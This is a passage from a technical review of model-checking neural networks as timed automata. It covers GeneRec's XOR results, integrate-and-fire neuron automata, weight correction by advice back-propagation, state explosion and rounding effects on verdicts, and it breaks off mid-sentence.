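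The ranges also leave out most combinations of starting weights. Every setting took all its weights from a single range, so the table has no network that starts with one weight at 0.1 and another at 0.9. With six weights, as in the 2005 network, the five ranges together cover only about 0.03% (5 × 0.2⁶) of the combinations between 0 and 1.

### Did GeneRec forget, or did it never learn?

Bowman and Su interpret the GeneRec results as forgetting. Forgetting requires the network to have learned something earlier, but the three formulas do not test for this because they define success by the current pattern alone. For example, a network that always outputs 1 is right for (1, 0) and (0, 1) and wrong for the other two patterns. If the patterns rotate, it satisfies recurrence and eventuality but fails stability. GeneRec has the same results for all weights above 0.2.

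GeneRec could plausibly get stuck in a similar way. Suppose all weights start at 0.3 and the gain is 50. A hidden neuron with at least one active input then has a net input of 0.3 or more, so its activation is within a millionth of 1 (σ(0.3) = 0.9999997 at this gain). Changing the feedback makes almost no difference to it, so its two activations are practically equal and its incoming weights stay where they are. The inputs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) therefore all produce the same hidden activations, and O1 gives the same output for all three. O1's own weights still change, because its error is the full difference between output and target. Training keeps pushing the output up for (1, 0) and down again for (1, 1), so the network gets some answers right without ever learning XOR.

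The BP column offers some evidence on the other side, because its zeros are surprising. With one output neuron and four patterns in rotation, a network can fail eventuality only if it gets all four wrong, round after round. It would have to compute the exact opposite of XOR, which is just as hard as XOR itself. A network that is merely stuck would not manage it. The SPIN model must therefore differ from this picture in some way, and there are several possibilities:

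- The network may have two output neurons, one for each answer. If both are stuck at 1, one of them is wrong for every pattern. Bowman and Su define success over "each output layer unit" without saying how many there are.
- The environment may be free to repeat one pattern. A stuck network that sees only (0, 0) never gives a right answer.
- The model may stop before it produces an answer, for example because a number goes out of range.

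In the first case, GeneRec's perfect score on recurrence is slightly more informative, because a network with both outputs stuck at 1 would not have achieved it. But the score still does not show that the network ever answered all four patterns correctly with the same weights.

A further query could settle the question. It needs a counter, streak, which rises by one with each right answer and returns to 0 with each wrong one. With the patterns in a fixed rotation, ◊(streak ≥ 4) requires the network to get through a whole round without a mistake. A longer streak would be better evidence, because the weights may change during the round. If a setting satisfies this query but fails stability, the network has at some point answered every pattern correctly and then made a mistake. Bowman and Su conclude only that GeneRec "may" suffer from this kind of forgetting.

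### Steep and shallow sigmoids

In follow-up checks, the group lowered the gain and found that GeneRec became more likely to satisfy stability. Bowman and Su explain that with a shallower sigmoid, the outputs differ by about as much as the inputs do. The table shows how much a neuron's activation rises when its net input rises by 0.1 from two different starting points.

| Net input | Gain 50 | Gain 4 | Gain 1 |
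|---|---|---|---|
| from −0.05 to 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.025 |
| from 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.00005 | 0.08 | 0.025 |

At a gain of 50 the neuron is almost a switch, responding strongly to input changes near 0 and hardly at all elsewhere. This is the worst case for GeneRec, which compares a hidden neuron's two activations and then finds either no difference or a large one. At a gain of 4 the change in output is close to the change in input at both points, so the comparison is much more reliable. The follow-up result fits this account. It also limits the main result, because the table of percentages describes GeneRec with a very steep sigmoid and its scores should not be taken as typical of the algorithm.

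The steep sigmoid may also have hurt BP. With a gain of 50, no biases and all weights at 0.7, the simple network's output for (0, 0) is within 10⁻¹⁵ of 1. Backpropagation multiplies the error by the slope of the sigmoid, which is practically 0 there, so the weights never change. But this can only be part of the explanation. By the same calculation, learning would be extremely slow at weights of 0.3, where BP scored 100%, and BPRec calculates its errors the same way but never failed. The neurons in the SPIN models are also more complicated. Bowman and Su do not discuss why BP fails where BPRec succeeds.

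### Exhaustive search or a longer simulation?

Bowman and Su prefer model checking because a simulation has to stop at an arbitrary point. How useful the exhaustive search is depends on how many different runs are possible from a given set of starting weights.

With a fixed rotation of patterns, training can take only one course, as in the 2005 model, and it must eventually enter a loop. All three verdicts follow from that loop and what comes before it:

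- Stability holds if every answer in the loop is right.
- Recurrence holds if at least one answer in the loop is right.
- Eventuality holds if there is a right answer anywhere, in the loop or before it.

The simulations that Bowman and Su criticise need only a check for repetition to find this loop. The check doesn't require storing past states. The programmer runs two copies of the network, one twice as fast as the other, and compares them after each step. Once they match in every weight, every activation that a later step uses and the position in the rotation, the slower copy is inside the loop. Following the loop once more gives the verdicts.

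Within a cycle, their models leave only the order of messages open, and that order does not affect what the network learns.

Bowman and Su do not say how their environment chooses the order of the patterns, and the percentages alone do not reveal it. If the environment chooses freely, the model checker covers many sequences that a single simulation would miss. The 100% scores for BP and BPRec would then be remarkable, because they would mean that no choice of patterns could cause endless mistakes. If the patterns follow a fixed rotation, the scores mean that each sampled network learned XOR with the patterns presented in one particular order.

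The study tested GeneRec on a random sample of starting weights. Model checking proves a result for each sampled setting, but generalizing from those settings to the whole range is a statistical inference, as it is with simulation. The group might well have learned more about GeneRec from a faster method that tested more settings.

### A model of visual attention

In the second case study of 2014, Su and colleagues use Uppaal to verify a set of properties of a large network that models the brain at the level of cognition, in particular an attentional spotlight in the visual system. The spotlight is a common metaphor in psychology for the way attention favours one part of a scene over the rest. They conclude that asynchronous updating, in which neurons do not all change at the same moment, is closer to biology, and report that it performs better in cognitive modelling than the synchronous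 updating of conventional networks.

Attention is a natural place to look for such a difference because it involves competition. *Synchronous and Asynchronous Integration of Dynamic Neural Fields* (Rougier and Hutt, 2008) discusses another model of visual attention, meant to select one of several identical stimuli. According to the mathematical solution of its equation, the model should fail when there is no noise and all activity starts at zero, because every stimulus ends up equally represented. Synchronous computation gives the same result.

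An example with two neurons shows why. Each is either on or off, and both receive the same input. When a neuron updates, it turns on if the other is off and turns off if the other is on. Both are off at the start. If they update together, they both turn on, then both turn off, and so on forever. If they update one at a time, the first to update turns on and the second stays off, so the first has won and nothing changes after that.

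Here the model checker has alternatives to explore, unlike in the XOR models with a fixed rotation. Either of the two neurons, Z and X, can update next, and the model cannot wait forever before the first update.

| Query | Synchronous | One at a time |
|---|---|---|
| `A<> (Z.On != X.On)`: one neuron always gets ahead | no | yes |
| `E<> (Z.On && !X.On)`: Z can get ahead | no | yes |
| `A<> (Z.On && !X.On)`: Z always gets ahead | no | no |

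The queries show that there is always a winner and that it can be either X or Z. A single simulation with one-at-a-time updates would show only one of these outcomes.

The advantage depends on how strongly the neurons compete. If Z and X are sigmoid neurons with a gain of 1, an input of 1 and an inhibitory weight of −1, both settle at about 0.60 whether they update together or in turn, and neither wins. One successful model is therefore not enough to show that asynchronous networks generally perform better. That would require checking the same network with both kinds of updating, the same queries and a range of connection strengths. The claim about biology needs different evidence, because model checking compares the automata only with the requirements that the modeller wrote, not with the brain.

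## How are spiking networks encoded, checked and corrected?

The XOR model's calculation time of 5 units was arbitrary, since another value would only have changed when each output came. A spiking neuron's output depends on the timing of its inputs, because two spikes in quick succession may make the neuron fire when the same two spikes far apart would not.

Spikes also suit timed automata. A neuron in the XOR network had to send a number, which a Uppaal channel cannot carry. Only a spike's arrival time and source neuron matter, so a plain broadcast is enough. The receiving neuron still sums weights, but it only compares the sum with a threshold, so the model needs no sigmoid table.

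### The integrate-and-fire automaton

De Maria and colleagues model the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Spikes raise or lower the neuron's potential according to their weights, and the potential leaks away over time. When the potential reaches a threshold θ, the neuron fires. Input then has no effect for a refractory period τ, after which the potential starts again from zero.

The automaton collects spikes for an accumulation period of fixed length T and then updates the potential p once:

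p := a + ⌊λp⌋

Here a is the sum of the weights of the spikes that arrived in this period, and λ, called the leak factor, is the share of the old potential that remains. A larger λ therefore means a smaller leak. The half-brackets mean rounding down.

Formally, the automaton has the locations A (accumulate), D (decide) and W (wait), a clock t, the integer variables a and p, an input channel xᵢ with weight wᵢ for each incoming connection, and an output channel y. It can make five kinds of move:

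| Move | Condition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | a spike arrives on xᵢ while t ≤ T | a grows by wᵢ |
| A to D | the clock t reads T | the neuron updates p and resets t |
| D to A | p is below θ | a returns to zero |
| D to W | p has reached θ | the neuron broadcasts a spike on y |
| W to A | the clock t reads τ | a, p and t all return to zero |

A has the invariant t ≤ T and W has t ≤ τ, so the automaton must leave A by t = T and W by t = τ. D is committed, so the decision takes no time. W has no edge that receives a spike, so any spike that arrives while the automaton is in W is lost.

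The neuron must reset t on the way to D. Otherwise, a neuron that did not fire would return to A with t still equal to T and have to leave again at once, so time would stop. De Maria and colleagues mention the reset in their text but leave it out of their list of edges.

Take a neuron with T = 5, τ = 3, λ = 1/2 and θ = 7 that receives one spike of weight 4 in every accumulation period.

| Period ends at | New input | Kept from before | Potential | Result |
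|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 | continues |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 6 | continues |
| 15 | 4 | 3 | 7 | fires |

The neuron then rests until 18 and starts again from zero. Its next spike comes at 33, and it continues to fire every 18 units.

### Two ways to treat time

This is the synchronous version of the neuron. Ciatto's 2017 master's thesis, *Third generation neural networks*, also describes an asynchronous version without accumulation periods. It updates the potential whenever a spike arrives, by p := wᵢ + ⌊λp⌋. The neuron in the example would again reach 4, 6 and 7 and fire at the third spike. But it would do so even if the spikes were a thousand units apart, because the potential decays only when a new spike arrives. Ciatto therefore limits this version to inputs that arrive at a nearly constant rate.

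The asynchronous version also cannot process simultaneous spikes together. If two inputs of weight 4 arrive at the same instant, the asynchronous version handles them one after the other and reaches 6. The synchronous version adds them to get 8, and the neuron fires.

Accumulation periods also introduce a distortion. If the two spikes arrive at 4.9 and 5.1, they fall into different periods, so the potential is 4 at time 5 and 6 at time 10, and the neuron does not fire. If they arrive at 5.1 and 9.9, they fall into the same period, and the neuron fires at 10. Spikes 0.2 units apart thus have less effect than spikes 4.8 units apart. A shorter period reduces the error but adds steps for the model checker to explore.

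A spike that arrives exactly when a period ends may count in either period, depending on whether the sender or the receiver moves first. The model checker has to check both orders.

De Maria and colleagues also assume that no connection delivers two spikes within one accumulation period T. The automaton would add them as if they came from different neurons. To prevent this, T has to be shorter than the refractory period of the sending neurons.

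### Inputs and outputs

A network also needs automata that feed it. A regular input generator produces a fixed sequence of spikes and pauses, followed by a part that repeats for ever. With s for a spike and P(d) for a pause of d units, the input of the example neuron could be

P(1) (s P(6))^ω

where ω means endless repetition. The spikes come at 1, 7, 13, 19 and so on, with exactly one in each accumulation period and none in the refractory periods. In the generator, each s becomes an urgent location that broadcasts a spike, and each P(d) becomes a location that the automaton leaves after exactly d units.

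A non-deterministic generator can send spikes at any time, as long as they are more than a minimum interval apart. It suits cases where nothing is known about the input. Ciatto adds a fixed-rate generator, which sends one spike at any point within each time window.

Each output neuron has a consumer, an automaton that receives its spikes. The consumer is the automaton Out in the earlier queries, and its clock s measures the time since the last spike.

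Whether a query holds can depend on the choice of generator. With the regular input above, `A<> Out.Spike` holds because the neuron always fires at 15. With a non-deterministic generator, the query fails because the generator may send one spike and then wait forever.

### What the checks established about one neuron

*Formal Validation of Neural Networks as Timed Automata* (De Maria, Di Giusto and Ciatto, 2017) first presented the validation of this neuron, and the later publications extend it. Some results are stated as Uppaal queries, and others are proved on paper.

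One of the proofs gives an upper limit for the threshold. If a neuron receives at most a_max in each period, its potential after any number of periods stays below

a_max (1 + λ + λ² + …) = a_max / (1 − λ).

A neuron whose threshold is at or above this limit can never fire. In the example, the limit is 4 / (1 − 1/2) = 8. A neuron with a lower threshold may still not fire, because rounding can keep its potential from rising far enough.

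The shortest possible interval between two spikes is T + τ, which the group also checked with a query. If the neuron needs n periods to reach its threshold, the interval is nT + τ. In the example this is 3 × 5 + 3 = 18. A modeller who knows this figure can check that the neuron fires regularly:

`A[] (Out.Spike && N.f imply Out.s == 18)`

The variable f becomes true after the neuron's first refractory period, so the query ignores the first spike. The query is much stricter than the two leads-to queries for repeated firing.

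De Maria and colleagues prove by hand that stronger input makes the neuron fire more often. Whether the neuron fires is determined only at the end of each period, so the time between spikes shrinks in steps. With weights of 4, 5, 6 and 7, the example neuron fires every 18, 13, 13 and 8 time units, respectively.

Ciatto states that the earlier query, in which n input spikes in the same period must lead to an output spike, holds for non-deterministic generators, but the published definitions seem to allow a counterexample. Suppose a neuron has three inputs of weight 1, a threshold of 3 and λ = 1/2, and all three generators send just as a period ends. The neuron may count two spikes in the old period and one in the new. Its potential is then 2 at the end of the old period and 2 × 1/2 + 1 = 2 at the end of the new one. If the generators send nothing more, the neuron never fires. The verdict must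 therefore depend on a restriction that the definitions leave out, or on a query that differs from the printed one.

The neuron keeps no memory of anything before its last spike, since the edge from W to A resets everything to zero. The basic automaton therefore cannot produce several behaviours of real neurons that Izhikevich listed in 2004. De Maria and colleagues prove this for each behaviour and propose a change that would make it possible.

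| Behaviour | Why the basic neuron cannot produce it | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
| One spike at the start of a steady input, then silence | no memory | a location that ignores excitatory input until the input stops |
| Bursts of spikes closer together than τ | spikes are at least T + τ apart | extra locations that send more spikes |
| Slower and slower firing under a steady input | no memory | a refractory period that grows with each spike |
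| A delay between reaching the threshold and firing | D is committed | a waiting location before the spike |
| A threshold that depends on recent input | θ is fixed | an update of θ after each period |
| Switching between regular firing and silence | θ is fixed | a threshold that alternates between 0 and a positive value |
| Firing under steady inhibition | only positive input can raise p to θ | using the absolute value of the input |
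| A spike after an inhibitory input | only positive input can raise p to θ | a threshold of 0 after negative input |

De Maria and colleagues report no running times or state counts for any of these checks. A single neuron should be easy for Uppaal to check, because its potential can take only a limited number of values and it returns to the same state after every spike.

### Spiking systems made of rules

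*Modelling and verification of weighted spiking neural systems* (Aman and Ciobanu, 2016) also translates spiking networks into timed automata, but starts from spiking neural P systems. Each neuron in these systems holds a number of spikes and a list of rules. One rule might remove three spikes from the neuron and send one to its neighbours.

De Maria and colleagues describe two main differences between their model and Aman and Ciobanu's. They represent inhibition with negative weights, while Aman and Ciobanu use forgetting rules, which remove spikes without sending any. They also measure the refractory period in clock time, whereas Aman and Ciobanu count how many rules the system has applied. A requirement such as "the next spike comes within 20 units" is therefore easier to state for De Maria and colleagues' integrate-and-fire automaton.

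### Turning a failed check into a correction

The group also used model checking to find weights, keeping the connections, thresholds, leak factors and periods fixed. The user states what the output neurons should do, and Uppaal checks whether the network meets this requirement. If it doesn't, the counterexample shows which output neuron went wrong, and a procedure called advice back-propagation changes the weights. These steps repeat until the requirement holds.

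The type of failure must determine the correction, so De Maria and Di Giusto's *Parameter Learning for Spiking Neural Networks Modelled as Timed Automata* allows only certain forms of requirement. In the queries that express these requirements, the clock g measures total time and is never reset.

| Requirement | Query | Advice if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The neuron fires at time t | `A<> (g == t && Out.Spike)` | should have fired |
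| It is silent at time t | `A[] (g == t imply not Out.Spike)` | should not have fired |
| It fires between t1 and t2 | `A<> (t1 <= g && g <= t2 && Out.Spike)` | should have fired |
| It is silent from t1 to t2 | `A[] (t1 <= g && g <= t2 imply not Out.Spike)` | should not have fired |

Suppose the example neuron has to fire between times 5 and 10. With a weight of 4 it fires at 15, so the query fails and the advice is "should have fired". If the correction raises the weight to 5, the potentials are 5 and 7, so the neuron fires at 10 and the second check succeeds.

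There is also a form for firing with a regular period P:

∀◊ (∀□ (s ≠ P ⇒ no spike) ∧ ∀□ (spike ⇒ s = P))

De Maria and Di Giusto point out that Uppaal cannot check the formula because of its nesting. Another problem is that the two conditions inside the brackets are logically equivalent, and both hold for a neuron that never fires. A silent network would therefore pass the first check, and the method would stop without changing any weights. The modeller could rule this out by also requiring that s never exceed P once regular firing has begun.

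### How the advice travels

In Ciatto's version, a neuron that receives the advice "should have fired" goes through its predecessors, the neurons that send spikes to it. It handles each one according to the sign of the connection and whether the predecessor fired during the neuron's current or previous cycle.

| Connection | Predecessor fired | Predecessor was silent |
|---|---|---|
| Excitatory | raise the weight | pass on "should have fired" |
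| Inhibitory | pass on "should not have fired" | raise the weight, which weakens the inhibition |

A predecessor that receives advice does the same with its own predecessors. When the advice is "should not have fired", the neuron lowers the weights of silent excitatory and active inhibitory predecessors. It passes "should not have fired" to active excitatory predecessors and "should have fired" to silent inhibitory ones. Each neuron reacts only to the first advice it receives in a round, so advice cannot circulate forever in a network with loops. Input generators ignore advice because the input must not change.

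Ciatto later adds a smaller weight change whenever a neuron passes on advice, and says that it speeds up learning. In some networks it is necessary. For example, a neuron may receive spikes only from a generator and fire when it should be silent. Because the generator is excitatory and active, the neuron without this change would pass the advice on to it and leave the weight alone. The generator ignores advice, so the weight would never change. With the smaller change, the weight falls a little in each round until the neuron stops firing.

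The method in the 2018 publications instead changes the weight of every incoming connection and passes on advice where necessary. Ciatto's procedures are the better starting point for an implementation, because in the version printed by De Maria and colleagues, both procedures return immediately when the neuron is an output neuron. The advice always starts at an output neuron, so this version would never change a weight.

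### Two networks that learned their weights

The diamond network has four neurons. N1 receives a constant stream of spikes and sends its own spikes to N2 and N3, which both send spikes to N4. All weights start at 0.1. N1, N2 and N3 have a threshold of 0.35 and a leak factor of 7/9, and N4 has a threshold of 0.55 and a leak factor of 1/2. All four neurons have T = 2 and τ = 3. De Maria and colleagues want N4 to fire every 20 time units.

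The method needed three rounds and ended with all weights at 0.3. The figures fit steps of 0.1, with failed checks at 0.1 and 0.2 and a successful one at 0.3:

- At 0.1, N1 fires too rarely to bring N2 and N3 to their thresholds, so N4 receives nothing.
- At 0.2, N2 and N3 fire occasionally. Together they give N4 a potential of 0.4, which is below 0.55.
- At 0.3, they give it 0.6, and N4 fires.

The last step works only if N4 counts both spikes in the same accumulation period. Under the published definitions, N2 and N3 first fire at time 12, which is also when one of N4's periods ends. N4 may therefore count one spike before the boundary and one after it. In that case its potential is 0.3 and then 0.45, and it does not fire. A requirement that covers all paths would have to account for this case, which De Maria and colleagues do not discuss.

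A second version of the method makes corrections while the network runs, and an extra automaton restarts the network after each change. The supervisor, an extended output consumer, accepts the network once N4 has fired 100 times with no gap longer than 20 units. This version needed two corrections and left the weight into N1 at 0.2 and the other four at 0.3. The lower weight has no effect on N1, which reaches its threshold in its second period either way.

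The other main case is a network of four neurons that inhibit each other. All of them receive constant input, and the goal is for N1 to win and silence the rest. The excitatory weights start at 1 and the inhibitory ones at −1. The final weights were 0.041 for the inputs, −0.719 for the connections that inhibit N1, and −0.817 for those that inhibit the other neurons. N1 wins because it receives slightly less inhibition. De Maria and colleagues report that the network has settled by time 70 on every path. The earlier conference paper by De Maria and Di Giusto gives 112 for the same network.

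Five corrections made during the run were enough for a network of three neurons. N1 had to fire at least every 10 time units while N2 and N3 stayed silent. Its input weight rose from 0.1 to 0.6, so its potential now reaches 0.6 and then 0.9, which exceeds the threshold of 0.75, and it fires every 7 time units. The weight from N3 to N1 also rose to 0.6, but this has no effect because N3 never fires.

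### Does the method always end?

Ciatto's main procedure repeats until the model checker finds no counterexample, with no limit on the number of rounds. None of these publications proves that it terminates.

Some requirements cannot be met with any permitted weights. For example, a neuron with one input, a leak factor of 1/2 and a threshold of 2 can never fire, because weights may not exceed 1 and its potential therefore stays below 1 / (1 − 1/2) = 2. If this neuron were required to fire, the method would repeat the advice "should have fired" forever.

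Corrections can also undo each other. If one output neuron should fire more and another less, a predecessor they share may receive opposite advice, and only the first piece it receives in each round counts. Ciatto trained two neurons, each inhibiting or exciting the other, to fire in turn every 3 time units. Training was to end after 35 correct periods in a row. The run came close several times, for example around time 2325, but lost its progress each time before succeeding at 4725. By contrast, a chain of four neurons that only had to produce one spike took 908 time units. Its weights rose one after another because a connection gets the larger increases only once the neuron before it has started to fire.

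For the version with corrections during the run, Ciatto suggests asking the model checker whether learning can succeed:

`A[] not (S1.Accept && S2.Accept)`

The supervisors S1 and S2 each enter Accept when their output neurons behave as required. If the query holds, the network cannot learn the behaviour under these supervisors. If it fails, the counterexample is a successful training run, and its last state contains the weights. But the order of corrections can differ between runs, so one successful run does not mean that every run succeeds. To check that every run succeeds, the modeller needs the query `A<> (S1.Accept && S2.Accept)`.

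The version that calls the model checker in each round needs a different safeguard. If the same weights always lead to the same counterexample, a program could record every setting of the weights and stop when one repeats. With weights in thousandths from −1 to 1, the diamond's five weights have about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ settings, so a repeat is certain in theory but may take far too long, and a limit on the number of rounds is more practical.

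### Izhikevich neurons and spiking controllers

Pradhan, King and colleagues (2023) say in *Model based verification of spiking neural networks in cyber physical systems* that the integrate-and-fire neuron reproduces only three spiking behaviours. To address this limit, they translate a richer kind of neuron into timed automata and verify all 20 behaviours on Izhikevich's list. They are interested in machines whose failure can cause harm, such as implanted medical devices, autonomous vehicles and space robots.

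Izhikevich's own model from 2003 shows what a richer neuron needs. It has a voltage v and a recovery variable u:

v′ = 0.04v² + 5v + 140 − u + I

u′ = a(bv − u)

I is the input, and a and b are constants. When v reaches 30, the neuron fires, v drops to a value c, and u rises by d. Because u is not reset to zero, it carries information from one spike to the next.

With a common setting (a = 0.02, b = 0.2, c = −65, d = 8), a constant input of 10 and steps of one time unit, the neuron starts at v = −65 and u = −13. The voltage v rises by 7 in the first step, and the neuron fires in the fifth. Firing returns v to −65 but leaves u at about −4.6, so with the same input the voltage falls by 1.4 in the next step. An integrate-and-fire neuron would instead repeat its initial behaviour after firing.

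The arithmetic is awkward for a model checker because the equation for the voltage v contains a square, and both v and u change continuously. Clocks cannot represent such changes, so the modeller has to replace the equations with small steps. Floating-point values for v and u would again allow only statistical checking. Scaled integers keep exhaustive search possible, but every combination of v and u may be a separate state. If v ranges from −80 to 30 and u from −20 to 10, both in tenths, one neuron already has 1,101 × 301, or about 331,000, combinations.

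Pradhan and colleagues apply their approach to two controllers. One is a PID controller, which corrects an error according to its present size, its sum over time and its rate of change. The other makes a car follow the one ahead. In such a system, the neurons' spikes influence the car's speed, which influences the next input. The requirement can then concern the distance between the cars and not just the spikes, but the model has to include the cars as well as the neurons.

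*Configuring Safe Spiking Neural Controllers for Cyber-Physical Systems through Formal Verification* (2024) also deals with controllers. It computes safe ranges for their output and reports results for five benchmark controllers. Using a safe range separates finding which outputs keep the machine safe from checking whether the network stays within them.

### Constraint solvers, probabilities and contracts

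A constraint solver can also check a spiking network. *SMT-Based Modeling and Verification of Spiking Neural Networks*, a 2023 case study, encodes the network and its requirements for the solver Z3 as conditions in linear arithmetic over real numbers. It also covers adversarial robustness, meaning that small changes to the input do not change the result.

The neuron with threshold 7 is small enough to show the idea. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be 1 if a spike arrives in the first, second or third period and 0 otherwise. The potentials are

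p₁ = 4x₁

p₂ = 4x₂ + p₁/2

p₃ = 4x₃ + p₂/2

The neuron cannot fire before the third period, because p₁ is at most 4 and p₂ at most 6. The user can then ask the solver for values with p₃ ≥ 7 and at most two spikes. There are none, because two spikes can raise p₃ to at most 6, when they arrive in the last two periods. The neuron therefore fires by the third period only if all three spikes arrive, so its response is not robust to the loss of a single spike.

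The solver works with exact fractions, so it avoids the rounding in the automaton. However, the equations cover only a fixed number of periods, so they can show that the neuron does not fire within three periods, but not that it never will. Searching the automaton can determine whether the neuron ever fires, because the search ends when the states start to repeat.

The number of conditions also grows with the length of the run. A network with 100 inputs and 10 time steps has 1,000 variables for its input spikes alone, which gives 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs. A solver does not try them one by one, but it may still take a very long time. Seong, Kim and Ko (2024) work on reducing this time in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*. They see spiking networks as a way to reduce AI's power consumption and argue that these networks must also be reliable.

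*Probabilistic Modeling of Spiking Neural Networks with Contract-Based Verification* (Yao, De Maria and De Simone, 2025) uses neurons that fire with a certain probability. It translates the network into a Markov chain and expresses the requirements in a probabilistic temporal logic. For instance, if four neurons are connected in series and each passes on a spike with probability 0.9, the spike reaches the end with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. This network satisfies the requirement "the spike arrives with probability at least 0.6", but not "the spike always arrives".

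Their contracts let a modeller avoid checking the whole network at once. A contract states what a part of the network guarantees if its input meets some assumption. For the example neuron, the contract could assume one spike of weight 4 in each accumulation period and guarantee an output spike every 18 units. Suppose this neuron feeds a second one with the same settings. To check the second neuron, the modeller can replace the first with a generator that sends a spike every 18 units. The second neuron's potential rises to 4 with each spike and decays to 0 or 1 before the next, so it never fires. The modeller can conclude this without exploring the states of both neurons together.

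*A Formal Tool for Verification of Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks* describes similar work on neuronal archetypes, which are small circuits such as two neurons that inhibit each other. Researchers verify these circuits first and then combine them into larger networks. According to the paper, state explosion still limits both the timed automata and the contract-based approach. The published examples of weight-finding are consistent with this, as none of the networks has more than four neurons.

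## How large a network can be checked, and does the verdict hold for the real one?

Most networks in the published checks are tiny. The XOR model has five neurons, and the spiking networks whose weights De Maria and colleagues found by model checking have at most four. The main reason they are so small is state explosion. Modellers usually try to limit it by simplifying the model, but each simplification makes it less certain that the verdict applies to the network itself.

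### Counting the states

A neuron automaton with the locations Input, Middle and Output can be in any of the three, so n neurons have up to 3ⁿ combinations of locations. A weight with 1,000 possible values multiplies this number by 1,000. With k such weights, the limit is

3ⁿ × 1,000ᵏ.

| Layers | Neurons | Weights | Locations only | With changing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-1 (XOR) | 5 | 6 | 243 | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
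| 4-4-1 | 9 | 20 | 19,683 | 2.0 × 10⁶⁴ |
| 10-10-1 | 21 | 110 | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 1.0 × 10³⁴⁰ |

A program that examined a million states per second would need more than seven million years for the first row. Activations and clocks multiply the number of states further.

These figures are upper limits, because a model checker stores only the states that the model can reach. In a trained network the weights are constants, so they don't add to the number of states. During training, m presentations produce at most m new weight settings if the patterns repeat in a fixed order, but they can end in up to 4ᵐ different settings if the environment can present any of four patterns each time.

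Clocks have a limit of their own. For m clocks, where cᵢ is the largest constant that the model compares with clock i, Alur and Dill's construction has at most

m! × 2ᵐ × (2c₁ + 2) × … × (2cₘ + 2)

groups of clock values. The XOR model has five neuron clocks with the constant 5 and Tester's clock with the constant 5,000, which gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁴. Zones usually reduce this a great deal, but they offer no guarantee. Alur and Dill proved that reachability for timed automata is PSPACE-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the description, and that it is as hard as any other problem of this kind. All known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case. Finite automata that run side by side without clocks have the same complexity, so leaving out the clocks does not remove the difficulty.

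### What reduces the count

A fixed update order mainly reduces the number of location combinations. If n neurons go through their three locations one after another, a cycle contains at most 3n combinations, or 15 instead of 243 for the XOR network. The weights still add to the size of the state space.

Symmetry gives limited help. Swapping H1 and H2 together with their weights leaves the output unchanged, so the model checker needs to examine only one of the two states. Ten hidden neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so symmetry can divide the number of combinations by at most that much. The largest network in the table would still have about 10³³³ combinations.

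Abstraction can reduce the number of states much further. The modeller chooses some conditions, such as "this weight is positive", and treats all states that agree on them as one. Six such conditions, one per weight, give 64 groups instead of 10¹⁸ weight settings. Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, apply this idea to a set of automata with bounded integer variables, where a trained ReLU network chooses the next move. One group has a move to another if at least one state in the first can make a move that leads into the second. The groups therefore include every real path and possibly some extra ones. If no path between the groups leads to an unsafe state, the original system is safe. If one does, it may be one of the extra paths. The method needs a solver query about the neural network for every possible move between groups.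 Vinzent and Hoffmann tested it only on Racetrack, a standard planning problem, and say that more experiments are needed.

The amount of computation statistical checking needs depends on the number and length of the simulated runs, rather than the number of states. However, it gives only an estimate, and Vinzent and Hoffmann point out that the user has to list the start states explicitly. It therefore cannot cover a large set of starting weights described by a formula.

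The number of automata in a model is a poor guide to how hard it is to check. *Discretization of Continuous Dynamical Systems Using UPPAAL* (2017) translates differential equations into communicating timed automata, one for each variable. Each automaton calculates how long its variable will take to reach its next value, then signals the others when it does. Biologists have used the resulting tool, ANIMO, on cell networks with about one hundred nodes. If the next step is nearly always determined, a model of that size can have far fewer reachable states than a model of five neurons that learn from patterns presented in any order.

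### A rounding error that reverses the verdict

Even if the search finishes, the model may contain different numbers from the network. For example, the earlier spiking neuron receives 4 in every accumulation period and keeps half of its old potential. If its threshold is raised from 7 to 8, it can never fire in exact arithmetic, because its potential after n periods is 8 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ), but the model has to round to whole numbers.

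| Period | Exact | Halves rounded up | Rounded down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 8, fires | 7 |
| 5 | 7.75 | | 7 |

The model that rounds up can fire, although the neuron it represents cannot. Using a smaller unit only delays this error, and with thousandths as the unit, the model fires in the 13th period.

Rounding down gives the right answer here, but it can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the neuron keeps three quarters of its potential each period and fires at 14. The exact potential approaches 16 and passes 14 in the eighth period. With rounding down, the potential reaches 13 in the seventh period and stays there, because three quarters of 13 is 9.75, which rounds down to 9, and adding the input of 4 gives 13 again. The model checker would report that the neuron never fires.

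It is also unclear which neuron is the real one. A program that calculates the first example in 64-bit floating-point numbers also rounds, and its neuron fires in the 54th period. So the model that rounds up correctly predicts that this program's neuron fires, but it puts the spike 50 periods too early.

Tools for much larger networks have the same problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a yearly competition for programs that verify trained networks. Earlier editions accepted a counterexample even if it slightly violated the requirement's constraints. A requirement with no exact counterexample could therefore have an accepted one, so one tool could prove the requirement, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organizers ran each counterexample through one fixed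 program and checked the result against the exact constraints. Outputs that missed by at most 0.0001 went into a separate category and could not count against a tool that had proved the requirement. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this program also rounds, so borderline cases still depend on the software.

### Encodings that keep the verdict safe

An encoding is sound for safety properties if the model includes everything the real network can do. One way to achieve this is to store two whole numbers for each potential, a lower limit that the model always rounds down and an upper limit that it always rounds up. If only the upper limit has reached the threshold, the automaton may fire or continue without firing, and the model checker explores both options.

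For the neuron with threshold 8, the limits after four periods are 7 and 8. The model checker finds a run with a spike, but that run may be false. With a threshold of 9, the upper limit stays at 8 forever, which proves that the exact neuron never fires.

The modeller can also calculate an error bound in advance. If the model rounds to the nearest multiple of a unit u, each rounding adds an error of at most u/2. Half of the previous error carries over to the next period, so the total never exceeds

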